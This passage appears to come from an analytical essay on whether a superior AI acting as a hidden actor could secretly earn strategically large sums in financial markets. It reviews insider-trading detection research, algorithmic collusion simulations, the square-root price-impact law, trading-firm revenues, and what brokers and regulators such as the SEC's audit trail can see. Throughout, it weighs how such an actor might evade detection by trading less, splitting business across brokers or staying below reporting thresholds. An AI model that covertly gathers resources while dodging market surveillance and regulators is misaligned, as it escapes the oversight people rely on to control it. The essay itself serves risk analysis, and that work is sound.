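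Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2017), in *Chasing Private Information*, studied a larger sample of 5,058 insider trades in 615 companies, taken from 453 American cases. When the news was good, someone who bought when the insiders first bought and sold after the news would have gained more than 40 percent in about a week. On the days they traded, the insiders accounted for more than 10 percent of trading in the shares and more than 30 percent in the options.

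Six of the nine warning signs in the stock market were unusual on those days, but only one, the range of prices within the day, moved in the direction theory predicts. The gap between buying and selling prices was again smaller than usual. The insiders' orders stood out more in the options market, because fewer people trade options than shares. The most reliable sign was an unusually high volume of options trading compared with share trading.

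Ahern found that a large imbalance between buying and selling predicts insider trading, while Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found smaller imbalances than usual. The two studies also differ somewhat on why insiders were hard to detect. Careful timing is probably not the whole explanation, because in Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's sample the market still looked unusually liquid when insiders got their information within three trading days of the announcement and had little choice of when to trade.

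All the insiders in these samples were caught, so they may have been worse at hiding than insiders who escaped detection. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta checked for this using cases that began after a 2010 law offered rewards to whistleblowers, since a tip does not depend on how the market behaved. The results were much the same. They also found that the warning signs worked less well against traders with more expertise. A superior AI would presumably hide at least as well as a hedge-fund manager.

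A hidden actor might also trade less. *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2023) found that insiders weigh the risk of prosecution as well as the effect of their orders on the price. The actor could lose its whole lead if discovered, so it would have a stronger reason than most insiders to settle for a smaller profit.

Newer methods detect informed trading better than the traditional warning signs do. Bogousslavsky, Fos and Muravyev (2024), in *Informed Trading Intensity*, trained a machine-learning system on trades known to be informed. Their measure rises before earnings announcements, mergers and other news. It works because it picks up combinations, such as a certain volume together with a certain volatility, while older measures used one quantity at a time. But their published data give one figure per stock per day, so a high figure suggests that someone informed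 is trading the stock without identifying the trader. A system trained on known informed trades may also miss an AI that trades in a new way.

### Learning to trade cautiously

If two or more informed traders agreed to trade less instead of competing, they would share a bigger profit and reveal less of what they knew. An explicit agreement would usually be illegal, and the traders would have to keep it secret too. Simple learning algorithms may be able to reach the same result without an explicit agreement.

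*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) places two such algorithms in an extended version of Kyle's market. Each period has a new asset, and both algorithms are given its value. They use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm keeps a table of how well every possible order has paid in every situation, and updates one entry after each trade. It starts with random orders and gradually switches to those with the best entries. It receives the last period's price but cannot communicate with the other algorithm.

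The researchers ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment, and each session continued until neither algorithm had changed its strategy for a million periods. The algorithms ended up placing smaller orders than competing traders would, so both made more money. Prices contained less information and the market became less liquid.

Trading algorithms colluded in two ways, depending on the market. Dou and colleagues call one of them collusion through "artificial intelligence". It arises when there is little noise trading and many investors ignore news about the asset. Each algorithm can then infer from the last price whether the other placed a large order. Both trade cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a big one, so an algorithm that places a large order to earn more in one period earns less in the next.

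In a noisy market, the price reveals too little for this to work, but the algorithms become cautious by accident, through what the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Suppose an algorithm places a large buy order just as many noise traders are also buying. The price jumps and the algorithm loses money. It then rates large orders as bad and seldom tries them again, so its estimate stays too low. After a lucky large order, it repeats the order until the average result corrects its estimate, so only the errors that favour caution persist.

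The evidence for this behaviour in trading algorithms still comes from simulations, and Dou and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept. Their algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second during American stock-market hours, that would take between three and a half and 8,500 years, although a firm could train its algorithms in a simulation first. Real markets also have many more than two informed traders, and adding traders reduced the effect. Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton that the behaviour is difficult to detect, but Wall Street had not had a scandal over AI-powered abuses at the time.

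Some critics, such as Brown (2025) in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, reject the word "collusion" because the researchers themselves rule out any agreement, communication or intent. This is partly a dispute about words, since the effect on prices is the same whatever we call it. But it matters whether the algorithms punish each other, because if they don't, a cleverer trader can take advantage of the cautious ones.

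Tran and Yu (2026) tested this directly in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. They copied a running market, made one trader in the copy place a more aggressive order for one period, and compared how the other trader behaved in the two markets. In Kyle's market, Q-learning algorithms had moved 86 percent of the way from competitive trading to perfect cartel trading. But the second trader did not react to the aggressive order, and the first gained 23 percent of a period's normal profit. With much less noise, the second trader reacted weakly, and the aggressive order still increased the first trader's profit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which received a plain description of the market and could reason before each order, traded almost exactly as a competitive trader should.

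Accidental caution would therefore probably not last once a much better trader arrived, because that trader would notice that larger orders earn more. A single hidden actor doesn't need to collude, because it already limits its orders to protect its own profit, as Kyle's lone trader does. The simulations are more relevant if several firms have similarly advanced AI. Those firms might keep information out of prices for longer than Kyle's model of competing traders implies, but they would also be more likely to recognise each other's trading.

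Similar AI systems could also reveal themselves by making similar mistakes. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents running the same model may share errors. If many copies of one AI buy at the same moment, their orders add up instead of cancelling out, and are harder to hide among noise trades.

### How dealers and rivals respond

The academic measures are calculated for a whole market, without data on who placed each order. A dealer who trades directly with clients, as is common in currencies, bonds and swaps, has much better evidence, because the dealer can record how prices moved after each client's trades.

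Suppose the middle price of a share is $50.00 and a dealer sells to clients at $50.02. Five minutes after it sells to ordinary clients, the middle price is still $50.00 on average, so the dealer has earned two cents a share. Five minutes after it sells to one particular client, the middle price averages $50.05, so the dealer has lost three cents a share. Even without knowing why, the dealer can charge that client $50.06, offer fewer shares at a time, or refuse to trade. Traders call such a client's orders toxic, even if the client has done nothing wrong.

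The same reasoning explains why American market makers pay brokers to let them fill small investors' orders, often at slightly better prices than the exchange offers. Small investors seldom know anything that the price does not reflect. On a public exchange, a market maker usually can't see who is trading, so it protects itself by offering everyone worse prices or smaller quantities. A hidden actor that trades there isn't graded individually, but it is in the position of Kyle's informed trader, who faces a market maker that watches the total of all orders.

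These defences work best against a short-lived edge. A client who expects the share to rise by five cents in five minutes has no profit left if the dealer charges four cents more. A client who expects it to reach $53 within three months loses little of the profit to the extra charge. But three-month trades allow few independent bets in a year, so the income is much less steady. A hidden actor therefore has to choose between fast trades, which produce a steady income but also a clear record of winning, and slow trades, which attract less attention but have to continue for years before even the actor can tell whether the edge is real.

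Other traders also look for patterns they can profit from. *Trading ahead of barbarians' arrival at the gate* describes modern "tape readers", who search electronic records of orders and trades for unusual patterns and try to guess the motives behind them. A tape reader who suspects that somebody is quietly buying a company's shares can buy them too. This pushes up the price before the first buyer has finished, so the first buyer loses some of its profit even though nobody has identified it.

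Traders who win repeatedly are easier for their counterparties to detect. In the dealer's example, suppose that five-minute price changes have a standard deviation of 20 cents, and that the price moves an average of five cents against the dealer after the client's trades. By the usual statistical standard, the dealer needs about 64 trades to distinguish this from bad luck, and an active client may make that many in a day. The trader who is right 50.75 percent of the time is harder to detect, but if that trader makes 100,000 independent bets a year, an observer who sees them all could detect the edge in a little over two months. In practice, each dealer sees only its own trades, so it needs longer.

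An insider who trades once leaves no record of repeated wins. One well-timed purchase could easily be luck, and the dealer who sold the shares may never think about it again. The risk comes later, when a merger becomes public and investigators know exactly which days to examine. If a trader keeps winning, there may be no announcement that makes any single trade suspicious, but every new trade adds to the evidence that the trader is not just lucky.

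An actor that trades often enough to earn a large, steady income should therefore expect some other traders to notice. The third premise, in its strict form, is probably false for such an actor, although one that trades less often and seeks less profit might satisfy it for years. But noticing that a trader is skilled is only the first level of detection. The price moves five cents after the client's trades whatever the source of the client's advantage, and the dealer has little reason to identify that source, because a wider quote protects the dealer either way.

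Other traders would also find it hard to recognize a superior AI from its trades alone. Many firms now trade with AI, so orders that obviously come from a machine do not suggest a machine that nobody else has. Success in many unrelated markets at once would be a stronger clue, since human specialists and most trading programs are good at only a few markets. But a currency dealer does not normally see a client's trades in wheat futures or shares. Dealers would probably suspect a superior AI only if they learned that the client had links to an AI laboratory.

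## How much money markets can yield

The second premise is that the edge yields enough money to matter strategically. Even if the actor stays hidden, the market impact of its orders limits its income. Researchers have measured this impact in many markets, and it is regular enough to estimate how much an actor can earn before the edge disappears.

### The square-root law

On average, a large order moves the price by

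market impact = Y × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

The order size is the total amount the trader wants to buy or sell, even if it reaches the exchange in hundreds of small pieces. Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price change, and Y is a number near 1 that researchers estimate from data.

Suppose people trade $10 billion of a company's shares a day, and the daily volatility is 2 percent. If Y is 1, a $100 million buy order, or 1 percent of the day's volume, raises the price by 2 percent × √0.01 = 0.2 percent. An order four times as large raises it by only twice as much, 0.4 percent.

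In theoretical models such as Kyle's, impact is linear, so the larger order would raise the price by 0.8 percent. For a small order, such as $1 million, these models predict a smaller impact than the square-root law does, 0.002 percent instead of 0.02 percent. Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025) warn in *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* that neglecting these costs can easily turn a strategy that is profitable on paper into one that loses money.

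The time a trader takes to complete an order has little effect on its total price impact. If a trader buys the same amount over four days instead of one, volatility over the whole period doubles and volume quadruples, and their effects on price impact cancel out. A hidden actor can therefore spread out an order to make it less conspicuous, but this won't much reduce its total impact.

### Tests in Tokyo and New York

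Most early studies of price impact relied on the private records of a single investment firm, whose trading might not be typical. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) used every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, with anonymous codes identifying the traders. Sato and Kanazawa treated each trader's run of consecutive purchases or sales as one large order. They then estimated the exponent relating price impact to order size, which is 0.5 if impact grows with the square root of size and 1 if it grows linearly.

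The average exponent was 0.489 over 2,299 measurements, which covered all the liquid shares in two periods. When the researchers simulated a market with an exponent of exactly 0.5, their method again gave 0.489, so the small shortfall probably comes from the method. They also measured 1,293 active traders separately and found an average of 0.493, with differences between traders about as large as chance alone would produce. Y averaged 0.84 by share and 1.5 by trader. An AI that places its orders more skilfully might achieve a lower Y than its rivals, but there is little sign that any trader in Tokyo had an exponent truly different from 0.5.

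*The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025), a second study of Tokyo data, looked for the cause. It found that each small piece of an order already moves the price in proportion to the square root of its size, and that this effect then fades with the square root of time. Together, these effects produce the law for the whole order. The researchers also shuffled the traders' codes at random, which joined unrelated trades into imaginary large orders, and found that these had the same impact as real ones.

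Some researchers have concluded that price impact is essentially mechanical, meaning that trading itself moves the price, regardless of what the trader knows. In Kyle's model, by contrast, the price moves only because the buyer might be informed. If impact is mechanical, a superior AI's order costs about the same as a pension fund's order of equal size, at least until someone learns to tell them apart. But the AI also can't avoid that cost by looking uninformed.

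More recent but weaker evidence comes from the United States. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, used Nasdaq's full record of orders for Apple shares over 178 trading days. The record doesn't identify traders, so Vasaikar treated periods in which buying or selling clearly dominated as single large orders, and found 1,012 of them in the first 20 days. The estimated exponent was 0.50, with a 95 percent range of 0.32 to 0.66, which rules out linear impact. Y was 0.69, or about 0.34 after a correction for mixing several traders' orders together. The study covers only one share and is the work of one independent researcher, and its method can't separate a single buyer's impact from that of everyone buying at the time.

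### Why the law holds, and why it matters here

Researchers still disagree about why the law holds. Bonart proposed in 2026 that it follows from the unpredictability of prices. Traders quickly exploit any predictable pattern, so prices move like a random walk, which after n steps is typically about √n steps from where it started. If prices behave this way both with and without a particular investor, then the investor's own effect on the price should also behave like a random walk, and n small orders should move the price about √n times as far as one.

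Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, object that a random walk is equally likely to end on either side of its starting point, so its average movement is zero, whereas the square-root law describes the average price movement in the buyer's direction. They also argue that Bonart's explanation requires market participants to work out which anonymous orders come from the same investor, which would be extremely difficult. They think the law more likely comes from the need to balance the volumes people buy and sell.

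Bouchaud and his co-authors describe a model market that satisfies most of Bonart's assumptions but cannot recognise an isolated order. Slow trading is cheaper in that market. With typical values, buying the same amount ten times more slowly would reduce the price impact by about 44 percent. If real markets work this way, a hidden actor that traded rarely and patiently could earn more than the square-root law allows.

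But the law seems to hold for isolated orders too. The three researchers work at Capital Fund Management, a hedge fund firm that often waits weeks between large orders in the same asset, and its data does not seem to show the discount. They plan to check this more carefully. Until somebody finds one, it is reasonable to assume the hidden actor pays the same as everyone else.

### The best size for a trade

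The law makes it possible to calculate a strategy's capacity. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published estimate.

1. A trader expects a share to rise by a fraction a, and buys Q dollars of it. Without impact, the expected gain would be aQ.
2. While the trader buys, the price climbs along a square-root curve. It rises quickly at first and then more slowly. The average height of such a curve is two thirds of its final height, so the trader's average cost is two thirds of the final impact.
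3. With σ for daily volatility and V for daily volume, the expected profit is aQ − ⅔Yσ√(Q/V) × Q.
4. The trader should keep buying until the impact equals a, because the next dollar of shares would then earn nothing. This gives the best order size, Q = V(a/Yσ)².
5. Putting this size into the profit formula gives an expected profit of Va³/(3Y²σ²).

Here are some results with a volatility of 2 percent and a Y of 1:

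| Daily volume | Expected gain before costs | Best order | Share of the day's volume | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.5% | $625 million | 6% | $1.04 million |
| $10 billion | 1% | $2.5 billion | 25% | $8.3 million |
| $500 million | 0.5% | $31 million | 6% | $52,000 |
| $10 billion | 0.03% | $2.25 million | 0.02% | $225 |

The first row assumes a great deal of skill. If the share rises or falls by 2 percent each day, a trader needs to be right 62.5 percent of the time to expect a gain of 0.5 percent. The last row assumes the success rate reported for Medallion, 50.75 percent. At that rate, a trader would need about 4.4 million such bets to earn $1 billion.

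Profit grows with the cube of the expected gain, or edge, so doubling the edge multiplies profit by eight. This is the best argument for the second premise, because even a moderately better forecaster could earn far more than its rivals. If price impact grew in proportion to order size, doubling the edge would only quadruple profit.

But the larger profit requires an order four times as large, equal to a quarter of that day's trading volume. Bouchaud and his co-authors note that researchers typically observe the law for orders of up to about 10 percent of a day's volume. The second row therefore goes well beyond the evidence. If the trader stopped at 10 percent, the expected profit would be about $5.8 million instead of $8.3 million.

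The profit is also sensitive to Y. If Y is 0.5, the value Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud found for European share-index futures and several French shares, the profit in the first row is four times as high. If Y is 1.5, the average for individual traders in Tokyo, the profit is less than half the table's figure. The figures in the table are therefore reliable only to within a factor of about four.

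A hidden actor that already has an edge can trade less than the most profitable amount (the optimum) and give up fairly little profit. In the first row, an order at half the optimum still earns 79 percent of the maximum profit, and one at a quarter of the optimum earns 50 percent. Trading too much is far worse, and at 2.25 times the optimum, the impact costs use up the whole expected gain. Small orders, however, make it harder to accumulate billions.

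### What the calculation leaves out

The formula includes the cost of buying but not the cost of selling. If selling costs as much as buying, the best order and its profit are both a quarter as large. The $1.04 million in the first row falls to about $260,000. The trader might avoid some of this cost by selling when important news has brought in many buyers, but a trader who has to sell quickly can pay much more.

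Situational Awareness, the AI hedge fund that sold most of its listed shares to Citadel in July 2026, is an extreme example. According to 证券时报's *罕见爆仓，华尔街巨头巨亏1000亿，发生了什么？* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, Citadel paid about 10 percent less than the market price. Citadel's main fund, Wellington, was up about 0.45 percent for July before the final week and finished the month up 5.9 percent, mostly because of this purchase. The sale took place under great time pressure. The Next Web's *Situational Awareness ran two auctions at once* describes six days of events that included a twelve-hour deadline.

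The formula also ignores what happens to the price after the order. Impact fades over several days, although a small part may be permanent. A trader who pushes a share's price up by 0.5 percent can show a profit on paper, because the average purchase price was below the latest price, but some or all of that profit disappears as the price falls back. If the trader buys the same share again the next day, the price is still higher because of the first order, so the same opportunity can't earn the full amount every day.

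Finally, trades made for the same reason can add to each other's impact. If the AI buys many bank shares because of a single forecast, its first purchases may push up the prices of those it hasn't bought yet.

For a rough upper estimate, we can assume markets with a combined volume of $1 trillion a day and a volatility of 2 percent each, and an AI that trades in all of them every day and is right 62.5 percent of the time. Ignoring the costs of selling, it would earn about $104 million a day, or $26 billion in a year of 252 trading days. If selling costs as much as buying, the yearly total falls to about $6.6 billion. An AI that was right 75 percent of the time would earn about $52 billion a year after the costs of selling.

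None of the trading records described so far comes close to this accuracy over so many markets. By this estimate, a good but realistic edge yields at most billions of dollars a year, while tens of billions would require an AI that predicts daily price changes far better than anyone is known to have done.

### What the whole industry earns

Existing trading firms' revenue is a useful check on these numbers. Non-bank trading firms earned about $114 billion in 2025, 45 percent more than in 2024, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026), which cites the research company Crisil Coalition Greenwich. Of this, $84.3 billion came from trading and investing the firms' own money, and $30.2 billion from market making. Banks earned $260.7 billion from trading, partly by arranging complicated trades for clients.

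Jane Street, a New York firm with 3,500 employees, earned more than any other. It took in $39.6 billion in 2025, of which $15.5 billion came in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). Reuters reporter Anirban Sen puts JPMorgan, the closest bank, at $35.8 billion. The three largest specialist firms have grown even faster since then:

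| Firm | Revenue in 2025 | Revenue in one quarter of 2026 | Profit in that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | $16.1 billion (first) | $10.3 billion |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion | $11.4 billion (second) | $7.4 billion |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | $7.3 billion (second) | $3.3 billion |

The 2026 figures come from Sen for Jane Street and from two Hedgeweek articles, *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility* and *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*. All three reports rely on unnamed people who know the results. Revenue here means gains minus losses on trades, plus fees and the gaps between buying and selling prices, before the firm pays its staff.

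So one firm can earn tens of billions of dollars a year from markets. This is important evidence for the second premise, and it shows that Medallion's limit of several billion dollars a year applies to one strategy, not to trading in general. But the firm's revenue overstates what a hidden actor could earn from forecasting.

Some of Jane Street's revenue comes from stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic and the computing company CoreWeave. Gains on these early investments count as trading revenue, and the published figures don't separate them from revenue earned by predicting daily prices. A hidden actor could make similar investments, but it would need a lot of money to start, and a private company normally knows who its large shareholders are.

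Another part of the revenue comes from market making, which relies on connections that the large firms spent years building. Jane Street, for example, trades directly on more than 200 venues. A hidden actor could not easily take over this business without becoming well known.

Unusual conditions also raised market makers' revenue in 2026. The war with Iran and large movements in AI shares made prices volatile, and market makers usually earn more when prices move a lot. Crisil Coalition Greenwich considers it unclear whether revenue will stay this high.

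The industry's revenue isn't a strict ceiling either, because it leaves out hedge funds and a superior AI might find pricing errors that no existing firm exploits. But these firms employ some of the world's best mathematicians and programmers, and they spend heavily on AI. A newcomer that earned $100 billion a year would almost match the combined revenue of all non-bank trading firms in 2025. It seems very unlikely that a newcomer could do this without an enormous advantage, or that it would go unnoticed.

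### Jane Street's bad July

Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026, its first month of negative trading revenue since 2016. The firm did not announce the loss, but it is well supported. Several news organisations reported it, and an internal note by Turner Batty, one of the firm's partners, confirmed that July had been bad and that the firm had since reduced its risks (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month in a decade*).

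A large part of the loss came from Jane Street's stake in the fund Situational Awareness. eFinancialCareers' *Morning Coffee*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Jane Street had invested $2.5 billion and that the stake had grown to $10 billion. Jane Street lost up to $7 billion of that in July, and about $8 billion more when it cut its other AI positions. It also lost money on Asian shares outside the AI sector.

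The firm normally protects itself with put options, which gain value when prices fall. Hedgeweek's *AI sell-off and Situational Awareness exposures* explains that these helped less than usual because AI shares fell gradually over the month instead of crashing. Many of the trades that lost money had been among the firm's most successful in the previous quarter. Some of the record revenue before July therefore came from taking risk in a rising market rather than from superior forecasting.

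The loss cut Jane Street's revenue for the year to about 25 percent below its late-June peak. If the whole drop came in July, the firm had earned around $60 billion by late June. It had still earned more than $40 billion by mid-August, more than in all of 2025, so it was never close to failing. Batty wrote that the firm's short-term trading "seems more profitable than ever".

This fits the square-root law quite well. A firm with tens of billions of dollars to invest can't put it all into trades that last minutes. Much of it has to go into larger positions held for longer, which are more likely to lose money together. A hidden actor that grew as large as Jane Street would probably face the same problem, however good its short-term forecasts were.

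Such losses can also threaten secrecy. According to 证券时报, Jane Street had to tell potential lenders about its July losses because it was negotiating new loans. eFinancialCareers notes that the refinancing means the firm will no longer have to publish its profits and losses. A trading firm can therefore become less visible to the public while its lenders still learn a lot about it.

### More markets and longer trades

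A superhuman trader might avoid these limits by trading in many more markets than any human firm. Profit is proportional to volume, so an AI that can trade 10,000 assets as well as a specialist trades one could earn thousands of small profits that add up. The AI could copy itself instead of hiring and training specialists, as human firms have to.

This would help less than it first appears. Jane Street already trades shares, bonds, options, commodities and currencies, and it holds positions for anything from a fraction of a second to months. The largest markets have therefore attracted strong competitors. Many of the other markets are small, and by the formula a market with a twentieth of the volume yields a twentieth of the profit. Lower volatility also reduces profit if accuracy stays the same, so a currency that moves 0.5 percent a day yields a quarter as much per dollar of volume as a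 share that moves 2 percent.

Longer trades are more promising. Price changes over 100 days are typically about ten times as large as changes over one day. Suppose the trader who is right 50.75 percent of the time could be equally accurate over 100 days. In the share with a volume of $10 billion, the expected profit per bet would rise from $225 to $225,000. The trader could make only about two and a half bets a year instead of 252, but the expected yearly profit would still rise tenfold, from about $57,000 to $567,000.

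Holding a trade for 100 days would require 100 times as much money, and the income would be much less steady. The best order grows from $2.25 million to $225 million. A profit of $225,000 on that sum over 100 days is only 0.1 percent, less than the money would normally earn in a bank. Long trades are worthwhile only for someone whose long-term forecasts are much better than assumed here, and even Renaissance had a much weaker edge over months than over shorter periods.

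Even an AI that could trade in every market would need others to trade with, and apart from the general rise of markets, one trader's profit is mostly another's loss. Citadel's profit in July came from the discount that Situational Awareness had to accept. People will pay something to trade, but if it becomes too expensive, market makers quote worse prices, funds trade less often, and regulators may intervene, as India's did against Jane Street in 2025. If trading volume falls by a fifth as a result, the profits calculated by the formula also fall by a fifth.

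How soon anyone would notice the losses depends on who bears them. If investors together own $100 trillion of shares, a trader who takes $100 billion a year from them reduces their annual returns by only 0.1 percentage points, which hardly any pension fund would notice. But most investors would trade with the AI only indirectly, through market makers, who would see the losses first. $100 billion is more than three times what non-bank firms earned from market making in 2025, so market makers would have to pass the losses on through worse prices or stop trading.

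Markets could absorb an income of a few billion dollars a year much more easily. Two billion dollars is less than 2 percent of what non-bank trading firms earned in 2025, and ordinary changes in volatility shift their revenue by far more than that. An AI with a strong edge in many markets could plausibly earn this much without forcing other traders to change how they trade.

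## What brokers and regulators can see

The law requires brokers to check a customer's identity before opening an account, and regulators can demand that information. The fourth premise, that brokers and regulators do not find out who is behind the trades, is therefore false from the start for an actor that trades in its own name. The actor could still stay hidden if nobody who knows its name looks at its profits, or if the people who look have no reason to act.

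### Who sees what

A broker has the fullest view of a client. It knows the client's name, orders and positions, so it can calculate the profit exactly. Banks that lend to hedge funds check these figures every day to make sure they will be repaid. But a broker sees only the trading that goes through it, so if a client divides its business equally among five brokers, each sees a fifth of it.

An exchange records every order it receives, including those later cancelled, but its records usually identify only the broker that sent the order. A clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller after a trade and guarantees payment, also deals mostly with brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets for shares and listed options, uses clearing-house reports mainly to decide whom to contact, according to its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail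 and Other Audit Trails* (2026). A daily report on large options positions does, however, cover individual customers and accounts.

Anyone who trades at least two million listed US shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times as much in a month, must register with the SEC as a large trader and give their registration number to every broker they use. A single order of $625 million, the best size calculated earlier for a heavily traded share, is 31 times the daily dollar threshold, so an actor that wants to make billions in the stock market must register or break the law. Brokers have to look for unregistered large traders, but they need to count only the trades they handle themselves.

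Two other American reports cover investment managers. A firm that manages at least $100 million of listed US shares must publish its holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter, even if it trades only its own money. This report leaves out short positions and futures, and a firm that sells everything by the end of each day has nothing to list. Hedge-fund managers registered with the SEC file Form PF, a confidential report that includes their funds' returns and borrowing. Of these regular reports, only Form PF shows profits directly, but a laboratory that trades its own money and runs no fund does not have to file it.

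The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, receives daily reports of every position above a certain size, and brokers tell it who owns and controls the accounts. These reports usually cover 70 to 90 percent of all open contracts in a market. The public sees only weekly totals for broad groups of traders.

European Union regulators get names more quickly, because investment firms must report each trade, including the identity of the buyer and seller, by the end of the next working day. When the firm made the decision to trade, the report also includes a code for the person or algorithm responsible. From the code, the regulator can see that a program decided to trade, but not how the program works. Brokers and exchanges must also file a suspicious transaction and order report when they have reason to suspect insider dealing or manipulation.

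The SEC has two main sources of data on individual trades. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database of orders and trades in US shares and listed options. Electronic blue sheets are the answers brokers send when a regulator asks who made particular trades.

| Source | Orders | Positions | Profit | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's broker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exchange | Its own only | No | No | Usually only the broker |
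| Clearing house | No | Yes | No | Usually only the broker |
| CAT | Yes | No | Only by calculation | Anonymous ID |
| Blue sheets | Completed trades only | No | Only by calculation | Yes |
| Large-trader registration | No | No | No | Yes |
| Quarterly holdings report | No | Some | No | Manager |
| Form PF | No | In outline | Yes | Fund and manager |
| US futures position reports | No | Yes | Only by calculation | Yes |
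| EU transaction reports | Completed trades only | No | Only by calculation | Yes |
| EU suspicious-order reports | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |

"Owner" here means the customer named in the broker's records, who may be holding the position for someone else. The data is also split between authorities. The SEC can see a trader's shares and the futures regulator can see their wheat futures, but no regulator has a comparable record of currency trades worldwide. A bank that finances all of a client's trading may therefore have a more complete view of it than any government agency.

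### The audit trail without names

Before the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) existed, investigators had to piece together an order's path from the separate records of many exchanges. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the CAT, a single database that follows each order from the broker who first receives it to its execution or cancellation. The exchanges reported it fully operational in July 2024, and it received 154 trillion records that year.

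The SEC originally wanted to use the CAT to identify customers quickly, but it has since removed the details needed to do so. In February 2025 it stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of people with American tax numbers. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (13 January 2026) extended this change to all customers, including foreigners and companies, and approved the deletion of the details already stored.

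Regulators can still link a customer's accounts, because the CAT gives each customer an anonymous ID:

1. The broker puts the customer's tax number through a formula that is hard to reverse, and sends only the result.
2. An isolated part of the CAT turns that result into the customer ID, which the broker never sees.
3. The same tax number always leads to the same ID, so a customer's trades through five brokers all carry one ID.
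4. A regulator who wants the name finds the account codes that belong to the ID and asks one of the brokers.

Brokers usually answer regulators' requests for trading data through the blue-sheet system within ten business days. The answer includes the customer's name, address, tax number and employer, so an AI researcher who traded secretly on their laboratory's plans would be easy to recognise.

Searching in the other direction is quicker. A regulator who already suspects a company can enter its tax number, get the customer ID and see its trades through every broker. The January order therefore protects traders less if they are already under suspicion.

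Supporters of the order argued mainly that a database of names would attract hackers. A criminal who knew investors' names, addresses and birth years could impersonate them to get into their accounts. The exchanges also expected to save $7 million to $9 million a year, and said that regulators rarely need a name immediately. FINRA agreed that it could supervise markets well enough by asking brokers for names when necessary.

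Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that identifying customers was one of the CAT's basic purposes. It argued that the change would slow investigators down while doing little for privacy, because hackers could still steal the same details from brokers and banks. The SEC conceded that its staff can no longer narrow a search by name or address, and that regulators may have to give up some kinds of work because asking the brokers would take too long. But it said that, in its staff's experience, the extra time usually does little harm to an investigation.

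The loss is greater for foreign customers, who may have several government ID numbers and give different ones to different brokers. The CAT would then create several customer IDs for the same person, and a regulator who found one might miss the rest. Names and addresses used to help investigators spot such duplicates. The SEC acknowledged that removing this information could delay "swift and covert actions" to protect American markets. Of about 144,000 foreign companies and other organisations in the CAT, three quarters had neither an American employer tax number nor the international code that identifies legal entities. But the CAT still marks these customers as foreign, and the exchanges have told brokers which number to use.

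Some in the industry object even to the anonymous ID. The trade association SIFMA said its members worry that once a regulator has connected an investor with an ID, it can follow all of that person's share and option trades indefinitely, without any evidence of wrongdoing. The Financial Information Forum, another industry group, pointed out that there are only a billion possible Social Security numbers. An attacker could run all of them through the formula and see which result matched. The exchanges replied that they keep these results in an isolated system and could not link a customer's accounts without them.

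The CAT's cost led to further cuts. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $56 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was about $249 million. On 27 March 2026, the SEC approved measures to save an estimated $55 million to $73 million a year, in a second order titled *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026). One measure ends the routine provisional linking of each order's steps on the day after the trade. Regulators can still request it, but otherwise they wait for the final version five days after the trade. The order also removed large-trader numbers from the CAT.

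In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether it should redesign or replace the CAT. It also asked whether to raise the large-trader thresholds fivefold, to $100 million a day or $1 billion a month. With those thresholds, an actor placing orders of $625 million would still have to register, but one that earned its money from many smaller trades might not.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) from the exchanges. Brokers and exchanges would report directly to the SEC or an organisation it chooses, and Congress would pay for the system, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). The American Securities Association, which had called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", welcomed the plan. SIFMA, FINRA, Nasdaq and the trading firm Citadel had supported funding through Congress,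 according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

Under the proposal, firms would report substantially the same trade data as now, so the change would not by itself make accounts harder to link, though it would make the system depend on Congress, which could cut its budget. The changes already in force delay an investigator by days or weeks. That delay matters if the investigator wants to freeze an insider's money before it leaves the country, but much less if the evidence is a record of success that takes months or years to build up.

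### Finding traders who win too often

Regulators traditionally look for insider trading by starting with an event. When one company announces that it will buy another, FINRA looks for people who bought the target's shares or options shortly before. It then sends their names to the companies and asks whether anyone who worked on the deal recognises them. This method will not find someone who profits steadily from trades unrelated to announcements.

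The SEC's Analysis and Detection Center, a group in its enforcement division, looks for traders who have been "improbably successful" across different securities over time. One of its tools, ARTEMIS, searches billions of past trading records for suspicious patterns and for links between traders. For example, two people who both bought shares before the same five mergers are more suspicious than one person who did.

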